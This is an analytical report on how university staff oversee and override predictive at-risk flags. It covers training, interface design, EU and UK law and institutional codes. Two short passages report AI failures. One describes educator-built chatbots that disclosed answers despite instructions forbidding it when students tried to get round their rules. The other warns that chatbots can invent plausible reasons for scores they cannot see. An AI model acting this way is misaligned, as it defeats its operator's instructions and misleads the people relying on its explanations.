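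Later research on child-welfare screening found that workers' decisions also reduced a racial disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimates that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children whose cases went to investigation. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The results on accuracy were more mixed, so the fairer decisions were not necessarily more accurate.

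Being able to adjust a model can also make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how American high-school students would do on a standardised maths test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a model's. In one experiment, about a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could change them slightly. Participants who could make changes forecast better, mainly because they relied on the model more.

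The participants were not teachers and did not know the students. The size of the adjustment they could make also made little difference. A university might therefore get lecturers to accept a model by giving them token control. That would help students if the model were better than the lecturers' judgement, but it would give a poor model more influence.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them outside education. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

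Staff may also leave errors in place even when they can see the right answer. The Greek school teachers, for example, only partly corrected the algorithm's harsh grades.

If these results apply to universities, overrides should help most when staff know something relevant that is missing from the model's data, such as that a student works on paper or has just returned from illness. Staff are more likely to have such information in small classes. Overrides should help least when a lecturer disagrees with a prediction but has only the click data that went into it.

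### Local control and equal treatment

Local control means students with the same record may receive different treatment. Suppose the course of 400 has 16 tutors, and one follows every flag while another clears half of them. Two students with the same score could then have different chances of getting help, depending only on whose class they are in. The same would happen if one lecturer messaged students below 50% on a quiz and another used a cutoff of 40%.

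Central control does not guarantee fairness either. A model that treats all paper worksheets as missing work applies the same rule to everyone, but it is consistently wrong about students who work on paper. Courses also differ in ways that justify different settings, as the results from the two German universities show. A threshold that flags a manageable number of students in one lecturer's class might flag most of another's.

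How much consistency matters depends on what students receive. If tutors only decide whom to email, some variation does little harm, and letting them use what they know about their students probably does more good. If the course has ten places for extra tutoring, a student could lose a place because tutors differ in how readily they clear flags or add names. It would be fairer to use one threshold across the course and accept overrides only for reasons that would apply in any class, such as missing data.

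Overrides can also widen or narrow differences between groups. In the audit example, staff could clear 22 false alarms in very different ways:

| False alarms cleared | False-alarm rate, Group A | False-alarm rate, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 32% |
| 2 in Group A, 20 in Group B | 5% | 5% |
| 14 in Group A, 8 in Group B | 1% | 21% |

In the second row, staff remove the difference between the groups. In the third, they make fewer mistakes about both groups, but a Group B student who would pass is now about 28 times as likely as a similar Group A student to be wrongly flagged, up from about five times. Tutors could produce this pattern unintentionally, for example by clearing flags more readily for students who talk to them after class. An audit therefore has to include staff decisions as well as the model's flags.

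## Training and interface changes

Tutors who are free to clear flags or add names still have to pick the right ones. A university can try to improve their choices through training, or by changing the information and questions the software displays. A change to the screen reaches everyone who logs in, including tutors who missed the training or have forgotten it.

### What staff learn now

The shortest training is a product briefing, such as the compulsory one-hour session for tutors in the Open University's science and technology pilot. An hour is enough to explain what a red mark means and where to find the click graph, but many of the tutors Olney and colleagues interviewed still did not know where the predictions came from.

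Many lecturers have also had some training in AI more generally. In a 2026 Digital Education Council survey with 18,114 responses from faculty in 35 countries, 64% had received some form of AI literacy training, according to SDF's article *Seeing is believing when it comes to AI usage*. In a 2024 Jisc survey, only 18% of British teaching staff said that their organisation had offered them training in AI, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four UK lecturers ‘now using AI tools in teaching’*. Provision has probably grown since then, but the difference between the figures does not measure that growth because the surveys asked different people different questions. Many staff in Jisc's *2024/5 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings* wanted better training and time set aside for it.

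Much of this training is about generative AI, which produces text or images. *Making AI work for students* (2026), published in November by the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, and the sector body Advance HE, also concentrates on generative AI. The project ran from June to September 2026 and drew on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. It covered teaching, assessment and AI literacy, defined as what students need to be effective and responsible users of AI. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, summarises its conclusion that effective use depends on both staff and students having enough AI literacy, and adds that take-up of the support on offer varies. A lecturer could take up all of that support and become good at checking a chatbot's answers without ever seeing a risk score.

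Further education in England has a similar gap. FE News' *Milburn puts Colleges at the Centre of Youth Transition*, an opinion piece from November 2026, criticises a major report on young people out of work and education for not specifying how college staff will learn to interpret learner data. It argues that staff who see a dropout warning need to know where it came from, which problems it could overlook and how to respond. University tutors could reasonably be taught the same things.

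### More trust, or fewer mistakes?

Many programmes aim to change how teachers feel about AI. Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology*, present a professional development programme for school teachers meant to increase their trust. They name misconceptions and fears, such as those about mass unemployment and privacy violations, as obstacles to using these tools. Correcting a teacher's false beliefs about a tool is worthwhile, but teachers can come to trust a tool more without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

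The tutor who followed 36 of the 40 correct flags and 30 of the 40 false alarms can illustrate the difference. The table shows how her decisions might change after three imaginary courses:

| | Correct flags followed | False alarms followed | Share of followed flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 | 30 | 55% |
| After a course that raises her trust | 39 | 36 | 52% |
| After a course that lowers her trust | 24 | 20 | 55% |
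| After a course that teaches her to spot errors | 35 | 18 | 66% |

The course that lowers her trust cuts her over-reliance from 75% to 50%, which would look like a success in an evaluation that measured only over-reliance. But it also raises her under-reliance from 10% to 40%. Crossing out a third of her list at random would produce both changes. Only the last course makes her better at telling the two kinds of flag apart, and evaluators could not identify it with a questionnaire about trust or confidence.

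Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Academy*, studied the best-documented recent programme for university instructors, which consisted of five sessions on generative AI over eight weeks at a private American university. Participants tried out prompts, redesigned syllabuses and compared results with colleagues. In questionnaires before and after the programme, they rated their own abilities from 1 to 5. Their ratings for assessing AI output rose significantly, but their ratings for knowing AI's capacity and limitations did not.

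This combination is odd, because people who get better at judging output would normally know more about where it fails. The survey was too small to explain it. Only 16 instructors answered the second survey, compared with 25 for the first, and the statistical test had an 11% chance of detecting a change in knowledge of limitations as small as the one observed. The most enthusiastic participants may also have been the most likely to answer both surveys. One facilitator thought that instructors had become more aware of how much they did not know, which would hold down their self-ratings even as their knowledge grew. A test with right and wrong answers could have shown whether this had happened or they had learned nothing.

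The instructors also had doubts about rating themselves. One group recommended replacing "I understand" in the survey with "I am beginning to develop an understanding". Their doubts were reasonable, since Zhang found a mismatch between school teachers' self-ratings and their test results.

Xiao and colleagues studied what educators did after training. In their course, 87 people working in higher education learned about AI's capabilities and limits, then built 214 chatbots for their own work. The researchers read the educators' instructions for the chatbots and over 17,000 messages from the educators, their colleagues and later users. Only one of the 187 chatbots for which educators wrote their own instructions involved analytics or prediction, so the study is about a different use of AI. It is still informative about the difference between knowing that software can fail and looking for failures.

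The educators tested their chatbots mostly by using them as a cooperative student would. Their tests covered 91% of the ordinary uses that people later made of each chatbot, but only 26% of the attempts at misuse, such as asking for answers or trying to get round the rules. In 92% of the failures where a chatbot gave away answers, its instructions already prohibited this. The educators had foreseen the problem but often had not checked whether the instruction worked. More testing was not associated with fewer failures, although only 36 chatbots reached outside users.

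A lecturer could do much the same with predictions, correctly explaining in a workshop that the model raises false alarms but never looking for one on her own list. Xiao and colleagues did not test the educators before the course, so they cannot say how much difference it made. Still, it seems right to build the training around past failures, as they suggest, because people told to "test broadly" tend to test what they expect.

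### Practising on students from last year

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly recommends giving software students repeated practice with AI output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the situation, or correct for the wrong reason, along with independent ways to check which kind they have. Universities could create a similar exercise with predictions, because they know what happened to last year's students.

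A session for the tutors on the course of 400 could take each past case through four steps:

1. The tutor reads an anonymised record as it stood in week 5, without the risk score, and writes down the chance that the student will fail.
2. The software shows the model's score, and the tutor can change her estimate.
3. She says whether she would contact the student and what she would check first.
4. The software shows the exam result and any relevant facts that the model's data left out.

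The trainer would choose cases of several kinds:

| Type of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct flag | The student stopped handing in work in week 3 and failed |
| Obvious error | Everyone has zero forum posts because the forum is on another website |
| Subtle error | The student did every worksheet on paper and passed |
| Plausible but unsuited to the course | The score treats a quiet fortnight as a warning, but the class was on placement |
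| Correct for the wrong reason | The flag came from late exercises, but the student failed after a bereavement |
| Missed student | The student clicked on everything, understood little and failed |
| Error without a clue | Nothing in the record distinguishes the student from others who failed, but the student passed |

The last type, a wrong prediction with no clue that it is wrong, is easy to leave out. If every wrong prediction in the exercise comes with a clue, tutors will come to believe that they can always find the mistake by looking hard enough. In a real course they often can't, and tutors who think they can will invent reasons to clear flags.

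If the trainer drew 20 practice cases at random from the course, they would include about two correct flags, two false alarms, one missed student and 15 students correctly left unflagged. Three errors are too few to practise on, so the trainer would have to add more. But tutors who see ten wrong predictions out of 20 may conclude that the model is wrong about half of all students. The trainer should tell them that the mix of cases is artificial and show them the real counts.

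One way to score the estimates is to take the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a fail as 1 and a pass as 0:

score = (forecast − result)²

A lower score is better. Hana's model gave her a 60% chance of failing. If a tutor who has seen her paper worksheets says 30% and Hana passes, the tutor scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the model 0.6² = 0.36. If Hana fails, the tutor scores 0.49 and the model 0.16. Judging who forecasts better therefore takes an average over many cases. The average also shows whether the tutor's second estimates, made after seeing the model's prediction, were better than her first.

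The past cases should come from a year when nobody acted on the flags, or the trainer should leave out students who received help. At three minutes each, 20 cases would take an hour, the same length as the Open University's session. Tutors could judge new cases a few months later to see whether they had kept the skill.

This fits what participants in Jisc's pilots of AI marking asked for. Jisc's *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* reports that they wanted training to cover when a tool is appropriate, where it performs poorly and how to interpret its output critically. But no published trial appears to have tested such an exercise with lecturers and predictions about their students. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025) says there is little work on helping university instructors reach the right level of trust, even for chatbots.

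### Showing how often the model is wrong

The simplest change to the screen is a line above the list: "Last year, 40 of the 80 students on this list failed. Of the 20 with jobs, 4 failed." A tutor who reads it can see that the list is usually wrong about students with jobs.

The screen could also show how much data is behind a score. Suppose two students each have a risk of 60%, one based on 25 similar past students and the other on 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is about 41–77% for the first and 57–63% for the second. Because the first interval is wider, the tutor should give more weight to her own information about that student, though the width does not mean the student is at lower risk.

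People seem to respond to such figures. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 196 people's trust in two examples differed by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, in the direction the on-screen percentages implied. It concludes that numbers can help people adjust their trust at least somewhat. But this result comes from ratings of trust, and a tutor who trusts a doubtful score less may still send the same email. The counts also need to come from a similar course, as the two German universities' results showed.

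### Judging the student before seeing the score

The software could instead hide the score until the tutor has recorded her own opinion. Once she has seen a score of 60%, she will find it hard to work out what she would have thought without it. If she records her opinion first, she can compare it with the score and name any student she is worried about whom the model has missed.

Researchers call features like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think about a case before they can accept the software's advice. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Buçinca and colleagues compared several versions, including one in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing only an explanation, but people liked it less. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes the finding that when the AI was wrong,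 people performed best in the conditions they preferred and trusted least. A university that asked staff which of two dashboards they liked could therefore choose the one that leads to more mistakes.

Some evidence also comes from education. The title of the paper on the trainee-teacher experiment mentioned earlier states its finding: *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. British universities and colleges have also tried having markers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

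In 2025, Jisc began a year-long pilot of AI for marking and feedback. It involved 38 colleges and universities, according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*. They used three educational products and general assistants such as ChatGPT, and Jisc required a person to oversee any marking done with AI. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that this was hard. The AI's feedback looked like a complete evaluation, so it could influence educators even when they meant to review it critically. Oversight also risked becoming a glance at the essay and the feedback before clicking "next".

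Jisc points out that the markers were using AI to save time, which makes it harder to blame them for carelessness. If they had to read each essay as closely as before and also read the AI's feedback, they might as well have marked it themselves. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* likewise noted that a process with proper oversight may not save any time.

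Jisc reports success with what it calls dual marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's draft, then gives the software those notes and comments on its draft, and the software writes a second version. The educator concentrates on overall quality and on what stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes up the details. This divides the work sensibly and could save time even though the educator still reads every essay. However, Jisc collected these findings from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations and did not compare error rates, so they are better evidence that staff found the method workable than that it caught more mistakes.

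Another product in the pilot, Graide, suggests comments based on what the same educator wrote about similar work, and the educator checks that they fit. This makes the suggestions easier to judge, as with the results of rules that lecturers write themselves in OnTask. But if an educator has always been too harsh on one kind of mistake, Graide will suggest equally harsh comments.

Dual marking will probably help less with predictions than with essays. A marker can read the whole essay and often tell that the AI is wrong. A tutor in week 5 has to guess how a student will do in a week 12 exam, and the model's prediction may well be more accurate than hers. Recording her view first helps her keep a good judgement when the model's score is wrong, but it may also make her less willing to change a bad one.

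If the software prompts tutors for an opinion only about flagged students, they can infer who has been flagged. It would have to prompt them about the whole class, or include enough unflagged students that they can't tell which ones are flagged.

In June 2026, Jisc asked its members to comment on a proposed pilot on human oversight of AI for the 2026–27 academic year (*What does “human in the loop” actually mean?*, 2026). In the first half, colleges and universities would work out together what meaningful oversight requires and write rules, checklists and review processes. In the second half, those that wished to continue would try these out with AI tools they already had. Suppliers could be invited to explain their products' oversight features, and Jisc says the pilot would scrutinise their claims rather than advertise them. The pilot would be open to anyone expected to oversee AI that supports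 judgements, including student services staff, so a university could bring its early-alert system. That would be well worth doing, since the marking pilots could not show how staff handle a prediction whose outcome is not yet known.

### Giving reasons and keeping a record

Nazaretsky and colleagues recommend that AI tools let teachers review, change and if necessary override recommendations before students receive them. A system could also ask teachers why they are overriding a recommendation. Having to give a reason makes a tutor think more carefully before clearing a flag, and the reason may be useful to others.

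But if tutors have to give a reason only when they override the software, accepting its output becomes the quickest way through the list. Tired tutors would probably do that, as people in the data-labelling experiment tended to when corrections took more effort. The child-welfare workers described earlier still overrode wrong scores when they needed approval, so some people will make the effort when a case is serious enough, but tutors are unlikely to see an email about coursework as that serious.

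A fairer design would ask tutors for a reason before they accept a flag as well as before they reject one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests a prompt such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" A short menu of answers would be quicker than a text box and would discourage tutors from typing a student's medical history into a system that dozens of colleagues can read. But if the same question appears 80 times, tutors will soon click the first option, so it may be better to ask about a few randomly chosen flags.

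The reasons become much more valuable if somebody compares them with the results. Staff on the course of 400 cleared 30 flags, and 22 of those students passed. A log might break this down as follows:

| Reason for clearing the flag | Flags cleared | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper work missing from the data | 14 | 13 |
| Tutor knows the student and expects a pass | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 6 | 4 |
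| Total | 30 | 22 |

When tutors cleared a flag because work done on paper was missing from the data, they were nearly always right. The data team should therefore find a way to record this work, which would also correct the scores of students whose tutors never noticed the problem. When tutors relied on a general feeling about the student, they were right half the time, which is no better than chance because half the flags were false alarms. There were only ten such cases, so this could easily be bad luck, and the course leader would want logs from several courses before telling tutors to stop relying on such feelings.

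Flags that a tutor clears are also easier to check than flags the tutor acts on, because the tutor's help cannot have changed the result. If nobody else steps in, the exam result shows whether the flag was wrong. The log can then supply training cases for the next year, much as Xiao and colleagues suggest doing with chatbot failures.

These changes won't work if staff think managers will use the log to rank them. Tutors who expect to be blamed whenever a cleared flag turns out badly will stop clearing flags. There appears to be no published study of whether university teachers make better decisions when they have to give reasons or when someone reviews their disagreements with a model.

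### Asking questions about a chart

A chatbot beside the dashboard could let tutors ask, in their own words, what a chart means. VizChat, a 2024 prototype, does this for learning analytics. According to *Responsible Institutional Analytics* (Marques, Ortiz-Beltrán and colleagues, 2026), it combines AI that can process both images and text with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant material and gives it to a language model to use in its answer. VizChat's developers demonstrated it in a case study, which can show that the system works but not that it helps teachers interpret charts better.

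Chatbot explanations carry an extra risk when the chart contains a prediction. A language model can write a fluent account of why Hana might be at risk without access to the calculation behind her score. The trained tutors in an earlier experiment followed more wrong verdicts when these came with written reasons, and a chatbot can produce an unlimited number of such reasons.

Marques and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that mostly asks questions. It works through a list of things that can distort a chart: how the analysts processed the data, differences between departments, course features such as class size and workload, and characteristics such as gender and age. It can also define terms. The charts showed student satisfaction, grades and use of the learning management system across a Spanish university, but did not include predictions about individual students.

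Eleven staff took part, four of them lecturers and the others managers or support specialists. Each read a summary of the list for five minutes, then interpreted two charts. They interpreted each chart alone first and then again with the chatbot, and the researchers counted how many of the listed factors they took into account:

| | Alone | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First chart | 1.73 | 3.55 |
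| Second chart | 1.09 | 3.36 |
| Both | 1.41 | 3.45 |

One lecturer first said that courses in the lower group were "simply weaker". When the chatbot explained that each point was a whole course, the lecturer began to wonder about class size, and later about workload. This was better reasoning, and tutors ought to ask the same kind of question about a list of flags.

The averages are harder to interpret. The chatbot always came second, so participants had already spent time with the chart and would probably have noticed more on a second look even without the chatbot. The chatbot also raised the factors itself, so the count partly measures whether people answered its questions. Nobody scored whether participants' conclusions were more accurate. Marques and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and that participants may have just followed the chatbot's lead.

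On the second chart, participants considered fewer of these factors on their own than before, even though they had already been through one full conversation about them. The paper gives this result too little attention. The second charts may have been harder, or people may have been tired. But there is no sign that participants had picked up the habit of asking the questions themselves, so a university should not count on such a chatbot to replace training. Ten of the 11 participants rated the chatbot's help with context highly, while one lecturer found its prompts too generic and wanted more direct guidance.

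### What the changes cost in time

The table shows the estimated extra time for one round of predictions on the course of 400 students. The estimates are based on half a minute to record an opinion of a student, a minute to give a reason and 20 minutes for a conversation with a chatbot, which is about as long as Marques and colleagues allowed for each chart.

| Change | Extra time | Closest evidence |
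|---|---|---|
| Past errors shown above the list | A minute for each tutor, and a yearly calculation | Ratings of trust |
| Own opinion first, for all 400 students | 3 hours 20 minutes | Trainee teachers, and staff marking coursework |
| A reason for every decision on a flag | 1 hour 20 minutes | None with teachers |
| Review of disagreements | Perhaps half a day a year for the course leader | None with teachers |
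| A chatbot conversation about every flag | 27 hours | University staff reading institutional charts |

None of these changes appears to have been tested with university teachers making decisions from predictions about students. Showing past errors takes so little effort that a university has little reason to wait for a trial. Recording opinions on all 400 students would take 3 hours 20 minutes. Split among 16 tutors with 25 students each, that is about 12 minutes per tutor, and the tutors know their students well enough for their opinions to be worth recording. A single lecturer would have to spend the whole time herself and would mostly be guessing about students she doesn't know. Discussing every flag with a chatbot would take too long, but a course leader could reasonably spend 20 minutes once a term going over the whole list with one.

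The university could use the past cases from the training exercise to test the costlier changes before they affect any student. Half of the 16 tutors would judge the cases on the ordinary screen and half on the new one. If each tutor judged ten false alarms, each group would make 80 such decisions. About 60 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 75% to 50%, though somewhat more would be needed in practice because each tutor makes ten of the decisions and some tutors are more sceptical than others. The cases should include an equal number of correct flags, to check whether the new screen just makes tutors reject more flags of both kinds. This trial would need far fewer people than the roughly 17,000 students required to detect a small change in pass rates, but tutors may take more care in an exercise than when they are working through a real list under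 time pressure.

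## Who has the authority to overrule the system

A well-trained tutor may still follow a flag she believes is wrong if ignoring it could count against her at her university. Suppose she teaches 25 of the 400 students, and the software has flagged five of hers. She thinks Hana's flag is a false alarm because Hana has handed in every worksheet on paper. The tutor can dismiss the flag with a button, but managers receive a monthly count of the flags each tutor has left unanswered for more than 48 hours, and only contacting the student counts as an answer.

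The tutor can dismiss the flag, but nobody has told her whether she is allowed to. Checking all five students' coursework would take 50 minutes, while sending five standard emails would take about five. If she dismisses Hana's flag and Hana fails, the log will show the tutor's name beside the mistake, but nobody will ask her to explain if Hana fails after she sends the email. So she emails all five students. The managers see a perfect response rate, and the data team never hears about the worksheets.

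The button let her override the system but did not give her the permission, the time or any protection from blame. The university could easily remove the penalty by counting a recorded decision not to contact a student as an answer, but she would still need to find the 50 minutes.

Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI*, describe four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose an overseer must meet: the power to reduce a risk, enough knowledge to recognise it, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Hana's tutor has the knowledge and, in a narrow sense, the power. The monthly count affects her intentions by giving her a reason to act against her own judgement. Viberg and colleagues note that researchers have written little about what oversight means in education, and most of the rules below leave universities to decide.

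### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when institutions use those outcomes to steer students' learning
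- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Under Article 14, the provider, usually the vendor, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse that output.

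Article 26 requires the deployer, here the university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A university that treats every dismissed alert as unanswered would struggle to show that its tutors have authority. But Article 26 does not give lecturers in general a right to override, because the university chooses the overseers. It could name one person in the data office and leave all 16 tutors on the course with no power to override a flag.

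Article 86 instead gives the person affected by a decision, here the student, a right to ask for a clear explanation when the decision is based on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A tutor who acted on a red mark alone could give little of that explanation.

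The high-risk duties for education were due to take effect in August 2026, but according to FE News' *The EU AI Act* they now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act does not govern a British institution that uses AI only within the UK, but it can apply where people use a system's output in the EU, for instance at a branch campus in Ireland.

The AI literacy duty covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and it has become weaker. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller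 firms in particular.

Universities also benefit from the change, although few of them are small. They must still consider what their staff already know, the setting in which they use the system and the people they use it on, so a workshop on chatbots would be a poor way to train tutors who act on risk scores. But a university could comply with Article 4 by offering a suitable course, even if half its tutors still did not understand base rates afterwards. Article 26 is stricter because it requires the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system to be competent. A university's duties therefore depend largely on whether its risk-flagging system counts as high-risk.

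### Whether a support flag is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, contain support for both answers.

On the narrow reading, a flag that only prompts support falls outside Annex III. The Commission separates summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they learn. It would count only systems that contribute to a final, summative decision as evaluating learning outcomes. Its examples of systems that should not be high-risk include learning analytics platforms that track engagement and give teachers insights. The Commission's definition of evaluating learning outcomes as appraising knowledge and skills against a standard also supports this reading, because a score based on clicks does not measure knowledge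 or skills.

The wide reading relies on the wording of Annex III, which covers outcomes used to steer learning and does not mention final grades. The Commission's list of uses for an evaluation includes identifying gaps in mastery and recommending remedial modules, and a support flag does something similar. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a learning assistant that gives students ongoing feedback but whose reports teachers also use when deciding grades. A tutor who sees a red mark against a student in week 5 and grades that student's essay in week 10 could unintentionally mix support with grading in the same way. Viberg and colleagues also read the Act widely, saying it classifies most AI-mediated learning tools as high-risk.

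Profiling supports the wide reading less than it seems to. Normally a provider can exempt a system in a use listed in Annex III if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission says that this exemption is never available for systems that profile people, and predicting a student's academic path is a clear case of profiling. However, this rule applies only to systems already within a listed use, so profiling does not by itself bring a system into Annex III.

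The narrow reading is the safer guess for a flag that leads to an email, because the Commission names learning analytics platforms directly. However, the guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the EU's Court of Justice. The same score could easily count as high-risk if advisers use it to move students into easier degrees, because the Commission treats tools that recommend a course level to educators as high-risk, along with systems that assign students to particular courses within an institution.

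The European Commission states that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. It classes systems that recommend a student's level as high-risk, even though it accepts that teachers may override the recommendation, because these systems could misclassify students if badly designed or used.

A university can also take on the legal duties of a provider under Article 25 if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. As amended in 2026, the article requires the original vendor to help by supplying technical documents, known limitations and access for testing, unless the vendor clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A university that bought a support tool on those terms, then used its scores to place students, could have a provider's duties without being entitled to the vendor's help.

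### Scores and automated decisions in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it, so a token gesture is not enough.

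A friendly email is very unlikely to count as a significant effect, but missing out on one of ten places for extra tutoring might, particularly if the student then fails the year. Nobody looked at most of the students ranked below tenth, although the university may believe that a person made the decision because a tutor looked at the list.

The Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been fully answerable, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

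This resembles a vendor scoring students for advisers who nearly always follow the scores, but the parallel has limits. A refused loan is a more obvious harm than a missed phone call, and when a university calculates its own scores, no separate company can be held responsible. The ruling matters most for universities that use an outside score to allocate something scarce or decide whether a student progresses. For them, saying that an adviser made the final decision may not be a defence.

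In February 2025 the court added, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a formula alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to information. Students could therefore challenge vendors' secrecy about student models where a score amounts to such a decision.

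The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The Act allows significant automated decisions more widely than before, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The test therefore usually determines whether the student gets the safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it.

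The Act sets no minimum time for meaningful involvement. An adviser who approves 80 recommendations in ten minutes spends seven and a half seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read the name and the colour. A decision would be much easier to defend if the adviser had spent ten minutes on the student's coursework and been free to reach a different result. But a high rate of agreement would not prove that involvement was meaningless, since people ought to agree with a good model most of the time.

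All these rights belong to students. Lecturers benefit indirectly, because a university that wants to show meaningful human involvement has to let someone disagree with the system. But lecturers cannot use Article 22 or its British replacement to insist on having that role.

### What university codes allow

Teachers are more likely to find permission to overrule the system in university policy. Jisc's code of practice, first published in 2015, says that learning analytics should serve formative purposes and stay separate from assessment. It says institutions should name who is responsible for the data, the analysis and the interventions, and consult key staff groups about objectives, design and monitoring. They should also explain to staff how to interpret the data, normally record predictions and interventions so that others can audit them, and consider the effect on workload.

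None of this gives lecturers the right to override the system. The code leaves the algorithms to qualified staff, and Jisc's October 2026 definition of understanding does not settle who may depart from a prediction. Auditable records could help a tutor who had good reasons for departing from one, but managers could also use them to find the tutors who disagree with the system most often.

The University of Surrey's *Code of practice for Student Learning Analytics* (2025–26) is more useful to a tutor. Surrey's platform calculates a daily engagement score from students' activity in the course website, e-books and lecture recordings, and can alert staff when, for example, engagement drops by two levels. The code describes these alerts as indications to explore that "do not tell the whole story", and calls for good judgement. It also says staff can refer a student for help whatever the engagement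 score.

| | Jisc's code | Surrey's code |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an alert aside | No stated right | Implied by the call for good judgement |
| Helping a student without an alert | No stated right | Expressly allowed |
| Time to check | Institutions should consider workload | No stated allowance |
| Protection from blame | None stated | The university will not use the data to start investigations into staff performance |
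| Changing the system | Qualified staff review it, after consultation | Managers and committees, with a consultative group |

Surrey thus clearly allows tutors to add a student to those who need help. This is the safer kind of override, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary conversation. Surrey only implies that tutors may dismiss an alert, and a manager could reasonably read "should be explored" as a duty to contact every flagged student.

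The protection for staff also has gaps. It does not stop a manager from sending reminders about unanswered alerts, because a reminder is not an investigation. Its wording also does not keep the data out of an investigation that began for another reason. The office that handles appeals and complaints can request learning analytics data too, so a tutor's decision to leave a student alone might later be used as evidence. That is right when the student has a genuine grievance, but the tutor would want her reason for ignoring the alert recorded beside it.

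Committees decide on changes to the system itself. Under the University of Leeds' *Code of Practice on Learning Analytics*, which Surrey drew on for its own code, a strategy group monitors developments and consults before proposing changes to the code, and a taught-student education board endorses them. Annual review is suitable for a policy but far too slow for a lecturer whose exercises moved onto paper in week 3.

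A university could close most of these gaps with a short rule that lets tutors contact any student, or decide not to, whatever the software recommends, as long as they record a reason. The record would count as a response, and managers would not use the number of overrides to judge tutors' performance. Allocating scarce places would need a stricter rule, so that students are treated equally.

### What staff bodies want

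In its July 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which represents academics in the United States, called for shared governance of AI technologies, transparency and the ability to opt out of using them. These demands go beyond permission to dismiss individual outputs. The report drew on a survey of 500 members at nearly 200 campuses. About 71% said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions on AI, with little meaningful input from faculty, staff or students.

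The respondents were members of one association who chose to answer, so the 71% does not represent American academics in general, and the questions covered all kinds of AI, not only learning analytics. The demands still fit learning analytics well. A lecturer who helps choose the outcome, inputs and threshold has less need to dispute the flags later. A full right to opt out is harder to grant. If one of the 16 tutors switches off the dashboard, her students may lose nothing as long as she finds those who are struggling in her own way, but they are worse off if she does nothing else.

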